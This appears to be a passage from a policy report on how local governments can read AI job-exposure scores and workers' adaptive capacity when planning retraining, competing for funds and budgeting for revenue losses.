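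A small county has too few unemployment claims for its monthly counts to be reliable. Suppose it normally gets 12 high-exposure claims a month. Chance would move that by about 7 in either direction, so even a 50% rise like the Bay Area's could be chance. Over a year the county would expect 144 claims, give or take 24, and a 50% rise would be obvious. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* explains that the state also hides cells with very few claims and assigns people to one of 14 regions by where they live. Nobody verifies the occupations that claimants choose.

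Unemployment claims also miss people who never got hired. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise among young claimants, but this doesn't contradict the payroll data, because many young people don't qualify for benefits. Vacancies are the natural check, and the Washington Employment Security Department publishes a monthly list of the 20 occupations most in demand in each county, based on online job ads. It also publishes weekly claims by county and by industry, and a local workforce board could ask for the same claims by occupation, pooled over a year. The December brief recommends that the state also use wage records to follow workers as they change jobs, which would directly test the assertion about exposed workers.

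US federal law requires large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. The notices are public and free, and they name the employer, but they miss small firms and jobs that employers leave unfilled when someone leaves.

For a small town, asking employers is probably the best use of a few days. The ten largest office employers can report how many clerks they have, how those clerks divide their time between documents and people, which tasks they use AI for, and any posts they have left empty because of it. If one insurance office employs most of Town A's clerks, its answers could move the clerical score from 0.6 to 0.4, a local difference that national data can't show. Employers have reasons to keep quiet about planned cuts, so it makes sense to ask staff too. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a possible model, a study in which 1,500 workers helped to assess 844 tasks in 104 occupations,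 including whether they wanted AI to do them. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Impact generative AI on state workforce* does something similar for state staff, with a workforce survey and a list of the most and least exposed occupations.

### Who could find another job

An exposure score also doesn't show how badly a lost job would hurt. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure this for 356 occupations covering 95.9% of US workers. Their index of adaptive capacity, the ability to get through a job loss and into new work, combines four things:

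$$A_o = \text{percentile rank of } \tfrac{1}{4}\left(z_o^{\text{savings}} + z_o^{\text{skills}} + z_o^{\text{density}} - z_o^{\text{55+}}\right)$$

Each $z$ measures how far occupation $o$ is from the average occupation. Savings are the typical worker's liquid wealth minus unsecured debts. The skills term measures how closely the job resembles other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones. Density measures how concentrated jobs are in the places where these workers tend to live. The last term is the share of workers aged 55 or over.

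Financial analysts and general office clerks both have 50% exposure, but the analysts are at the 99th percentile of adaptive capacity and the clerks at the 22nd. Across occupations, exposure and adaptive capacity have a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 86% of those 6.1 million are women. Court, municipal and license clerks have one of the lowest adaptive capacity scores, so a city council may well employ some of these vulnerable workers.

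The map of these workers is quite different from the exposure maps. They hold 3.9% of jobs in the average area, and their share is largest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky. It is 2.9% in San Jose and 3.1% in Seattle. MyNorthwest reported the Seattle result under the headline "Nearly 73,000 Seattle jobs highly vulnerable to AI, new study finds", but Manning and Aguirre use "vulnerable" for workers who would struggle if they lost their jobs and do not predict that they will lose them.

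The local figures share the main weakness of the exposure maps. Each occupation has one capacity score for the whole country, so the figures assign a clerk in Laramie the savings of the average American clerk. Even the density term is a national average for the occupation, so Laramie's figure doesn't reflect how few other employers are there. The savings estimate for an occupation can come from as few as 15 survey respondents.

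The index also treats a young workforce as an advantage, based on evidence from past layoffs, but the clearest fall in the payroll data is among workers aged 22 to 25. That evidence comes mostly from local layoffs, after which a dismissed secretary could look for similar work at another firm. If AI reduced demand for secretaries everywhere at once, similar work would be scarce. The index is still a sensible guide to which exposed occupations to worry about first, because the gap between analysts and clerks is far too large for these problems to explain.

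### Choosing whom to train

A policymaker planning a training program needs to compare occupations within a town, not to know the town's average exposure or rank. The evidence for this comparison is much better, because exposure scores agree more about occupations than about places. It is enough to find occupations that are rated as exposed on several scores, employ many people locally and have workers with low adaptive capacity. The policymaker can then call a few employers to check that the local jobs resemble the national description.

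The choice of score can still send the money to the wrong people. Mouchel and colleagues found that 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in highly exposed occupations under the 2023 benchmark, but only 0.5% are under the version of their index fitted to Claude usage. They attribute most of that shift to Claude's well-paid users, and recommend the unfitted version for describing what AI can do. Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund. When they weighted exposure by platform use, $3.87 billion went to occupations with above-median wages in which more than 60% of workers have a degree. Weighting by the actual workforce moved money toward middle-wage occupations. A mistake here would mostly hurt clerks, who would lose training places to analysts with savings and good prospects.

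What retraining should teach is a separate question. Gupta and Kumar argue against retraining everyone as a software engineer, and Washington's brief partly supports them, since software developers are among the state's largest exposed occupations. Gupta and Kumar expect new work for people who know a field well enough to check an AI system, such as a former paralegal who can spot an invented contract clause. That seems plausible for paralegals, but it's less clear how many payroll clerks a town would need to check AI systems.

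### Bidding for funds against other areas

A rank does the most damage when areas compete for money. In Manning and Aguirre's data, 90% of 927 areas have between 3.1% and 5.2% of their workers in vulnerable occupations, which is about 40 areas for every tenth of a percentage point. In an area with 10,000 jobs, a tenth of a point is ten people, so a survey that misclassified ten clerks could move the area about 40 places.

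Each bidder can also pick the measure that suits it. Seattle could cite the highest exposure in its state, and Laramie one of the highest shares of vulnerable workers in the country, and both would be quoting real research. A funder can prevent this by choosing the same scores for every applicant and publishing an interval for each place, as in the simulation for the two towns.

How the funder turns scores into money matters as much. Suppose Town A and Town B have workforces of equal size and compete for $1 million. If all the money goes to the more exposed town, Town A gets it under method 1 and Town B gets it under method 2. If the funder divides the money in proportion to exposure, Town A gets about $554,000 under method 1 and $485,000 under method 2, so the choice of method changes its share by about $70,000 instead of $1 million. A proportional split gives something to nearly everyone,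 which is a drawback if a program needs a minimum size to work. The funder could then sort areas into two or three broad bands and use local evidence, such as claims and employers' answers, to choose within a band.

A bidder who uses an inflated exposure figure might win money at the expense of a town that needs it more. A bid that gives the number of clerks, names the main employers and reports their plans takes more work to write but is harder to dispute.

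### Planning for lost tax revenue

An exposure figure alone does not justify cutting a budget. Revenue depends on wages, spending and profits as well as the number of jobs, and these can move in different directions. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *June 2026 economic report* (2026) shows that the state had 7,700 fewer non-farm jobs in May than a year earlier. Yet its main revenue collections from May 11 to June 10 were 4.6% higher than in the same period of 2025. The state had still lowered its 2025–2027 revenue projection by $427 million because of weaker personal income and job growth. So the state's regular revenue forecast already responds to a slowdown, whatever causes it.

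In *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*, labor economists Cunningham and Tauer (2026) start from the state's projections to 2034, which already incorporate federal research on AI, and apply them to the Rogue Valley in southern Oregon.

A local policymaker can use an exposure figure to stress-test the town's budget. For Town A, the illustrative range ran from a gain of 0.6% of jobs to a loss of 3.6%. If the town collects $20 million a year in taxes that rise and fall in proportion to employment, its annual revenue could rise by as much as $120,000 or fall by as much as $720,000. The loss could be larger if the lost jobs are well-paid office jobs, and smaller if profits rise.

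Overestimating and underestimating local job losses are not equally harmful. A town that puts $300,000 into a reserve and never needs it can spend the money the following year. A town that closes its library because it expects losses may find it hard to reopen. If losses come and a town hasn't prepared, it may have to make cuts in the middle of a budget year. A moderate reserve, which the town revises as unemployment claims and tax receipts come in, costs little whether or not the losses come. A town whose taxes come largely from one office employer has more reason to hold a larger reserve, and can tell this without an exposure score.

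### The cost of waiting

Local governments have reason to act before the data improve, because unemployment claims rise only after people have lost their jobs, and a study that could settle how AI affects a region will arrive years later. Gupta and Kumar argue that support works better before a layoff notice than after it. They don't test this, but it's reasonable, since someone with a job has more time and money for a course than someone without a job.

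How much to do before layoffs are announced depends mainly on price. Suppose a full retraining course costs $3,000 and saves a clerk who loses her job $10,000 in lost wages by getting her back to work sooner. Offering it to clerks in advance is worthwhile only if at least 30% of them will lose their jobs. Under the assumptions of Town A's forecast, between 1% and 10% will lose their jobs by method 1 and at most 7% by method 2, so the full course isn't worth offering early. A $300 short course with the same benefit would break even at 3%, which is within both ranges, so it might be. After a layoff notice, nearly everyone on the list needs help, so the $3,000 course is worthwhile even if it is then only half as effective. These calculations leave out any benefit to clerks who keep their jobs, which would favor acting early.

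Rough exposure figures are good enough for deciding on inexpensive steps, and the choice of exposure score barely affects which steps are inexpensive. According to the California Employment Development Department, the state has paid nearly $750,000 for an AI workforce strategy covering its 45 local workforce boards, or about $17,000 per board. Even if half of those boards never see an AI layoff, the state will have wasted little money.

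The same reasoning counts against tying a budget to a rank. Large sums would depend on differences that a new scoring model or a few survey answers can reverse, and a place that drops down the list might have to close a program halfway through a course. A county could instead pay for the employer survey and the short courses now, and set aside money for full retraining until a year's high-exposure claims are clearly above their usual level or a large office employer files a layoff notice.
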